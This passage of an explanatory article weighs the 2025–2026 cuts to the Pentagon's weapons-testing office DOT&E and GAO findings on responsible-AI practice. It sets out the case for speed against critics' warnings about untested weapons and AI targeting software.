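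Ten projects cannot represent the department, which had counted 378 by February 2026 and thought the real total was higher. GAO did not pick the ten at random, and some were at an early stage. Even in a random sample, four out of ten would be consistent with anything from 12% to 74% of all projects. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo and do not have the force of a department instruction. The survey also took place before the January strategy, so it cannot show the strategy's effects.

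Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post about the audit, reports that the Air Force complained in a written answer that it could not learn enough about the data and algorithms behind companies' proprietary models. The department's testing manual says that testers should have access to training data, so at least one service was struggling to get the access the manual calls for. The Marine Corps answered that the department's tools for responsible AI were not available on classified systems, where much of the work on targets takes place.

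The department agreed to give the council a charter and to address the staffing shortage. NPR reported that the department had done neither by 22 October.

### The case for the cuts

DOT&E reviews the plans and results of service test agencies already independent of the weapon's developers, so a programme may have to argue the same point twice. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office, and that these made it harder to get the best systems to troops quickly. His spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the order returned DOT&E to its role as an overseer and gave the services and combatant commands "greater trust". The office costs about $377 million a year, and Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million of that.

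There are some reasons to trust the services. Their test agencies employ the people who run the trials, know the equipment and talk to its users, and in 2015 the services had some grounds for telling GAO that DOT&E asked for too much. GAO acknowledged in its audit of the cuts that they streamlined some processes. Reformers and testers also agree on some changes, since testers have wanted for years to start earlier in a programme and to test in short cycles.

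Hegseth's larger argument is that delay is dangerous. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025, meaning that the department should accept more failed purchases so that troops do not go to war with old equipment. In a speech at SpaceX in January, he applied this to AI, saying that the dangers of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely an AI does what people intend. The mine-resistant vehicles for Iraq are evidence for his argument, since more people would have died under a more cautious schedule. The war in Ukraine also supports it, because an army that took a year to test a drone's software would be certifying a version its enemy had already learned to jam.

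The trade works if the risk stays in acquisition, where a prototype that fails on the range costs the department money but teaches it something. But when a fault gets through because nobody looked for it, the soldiers who rely on the weapon and the civilians near its target bear the risk. The savings are also small next to what a failed weapon can cost. The army spent about $1.8 billion on the Sergeant York before operational tests led to its cancellation, which equals six years of the savings Hegseth expects, without adjusting for inflation.

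### What critics reply

Robert Behler, a test pilot who directed DOT&E in Trump's first term, doubted that 30 people could do everything the law requires. "It's an enormous job, especially the annual report," he told USNI News, in remarks that CBS News carried. The office did produce the report, so he was too pessimistic about that. It runs to at least 347 pages, against 498 the year before. A report can appear on time and still rest on less thorough work, and its length is a poor measure of how closely anyone examined each programme.

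In their letter, Warren and Norcross quote Behler's predecessor, Michael Gilmore, on the mine-resistant vehicles, in which DOT&E found deficiencies that engineers then corrected. They claim that the corrections saved more than 2,000 service members' lives. That overstates the testers' contribution, since even the benefit of the vehicles as a whole is disputed.

The cuts could also delay weapons programmes. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that services might take shortcuts and that current and future programmes might be delayed. The law still requires the director to approve test plans for major programmes before testing starts. If five people must read the plans that 19 used to read, some programmes will have to wait for approval. The official also asked how the cuts would affect the department's ability to test and field AI.

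Critics also doubt that the services can fill the gap. The services' test agencies answer to service chiefs, who want the weapons being tested, and the August 2026 letter refers to the services reducing their own testing capabilities, though it gives no figures. DOT&E's planned study of the whole department's test workforce suggests that the losses extend beyond one office. Roger Wicker, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee and a critic from Hegseth's own Republican Party, said that the cuts "would amount to a reversal of congressional policy".

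### Shown harm and predicted harm

The evidence that the cuts damaged the office is strong. It lost staff, expertise, senior rank and two months of easy access to data, and the remaining staff each cover more programmes. GAO concluded that this raises the chance of troops receiving weapons with "undocumented shortfalls" in how well they work or survive. Military Times notes that the audit identifies a risk, not a confirmed case. No public evidence ties the cuts, the board's waivers or the 30-day rule to a weapon that failed in combat or an attack on the wrong target. The school in Minab was hit nine months after the cuts began, but the leaked findings point to an old database entry, and nobody has shown that a better-staffed DOT&E would have checked that entry.

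The lack of cases is partly due to how little time has passed. Major programmes take so long to deliver that most weapons reaching troops in 2026 had their main tests before the cuts. Commercial AI is delivered much faster, so any harm would probably show up there first. A fault that nobody documented is also hard to trace to a missing test, because investigators would have to know what the test would have covered and whether the old office would have insisted on it.

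Proof of the benefits is just as hard to find. According to Warren and her colleagues, the department had not given Congress the analysis behind the cuts or the estimate of savings by August 2026. No one has publicly identified a weapon that reached troops sooner because DOT&E was smaller. Hegseth's claim that slowness is the greater danger is also a prediction, and it is weakest for software that picks targets on land, because its mistakes are hard to detect.

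A large testing office does not guarantee that known faults get fixed. DOT&E was almost 20 years old when Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, after operational tests had revealed the classification fault. Restoring every lost post would make testers more likely to find the next such fault, but would not by itself oblige a service to fix it.

About 90 programmes left DOT&E's oversight list in a single year. For those that left because DOT&E judged oversight unnecessary, the department could count the serious faults that appear after fielding and compare the totals with those for similar programmes that stayed on the list. The comparison would be imperfect because DOT&E presumably tried to drop the safer programmes. Someone would also have to keep records on the programmes DOT&E no longer watches.
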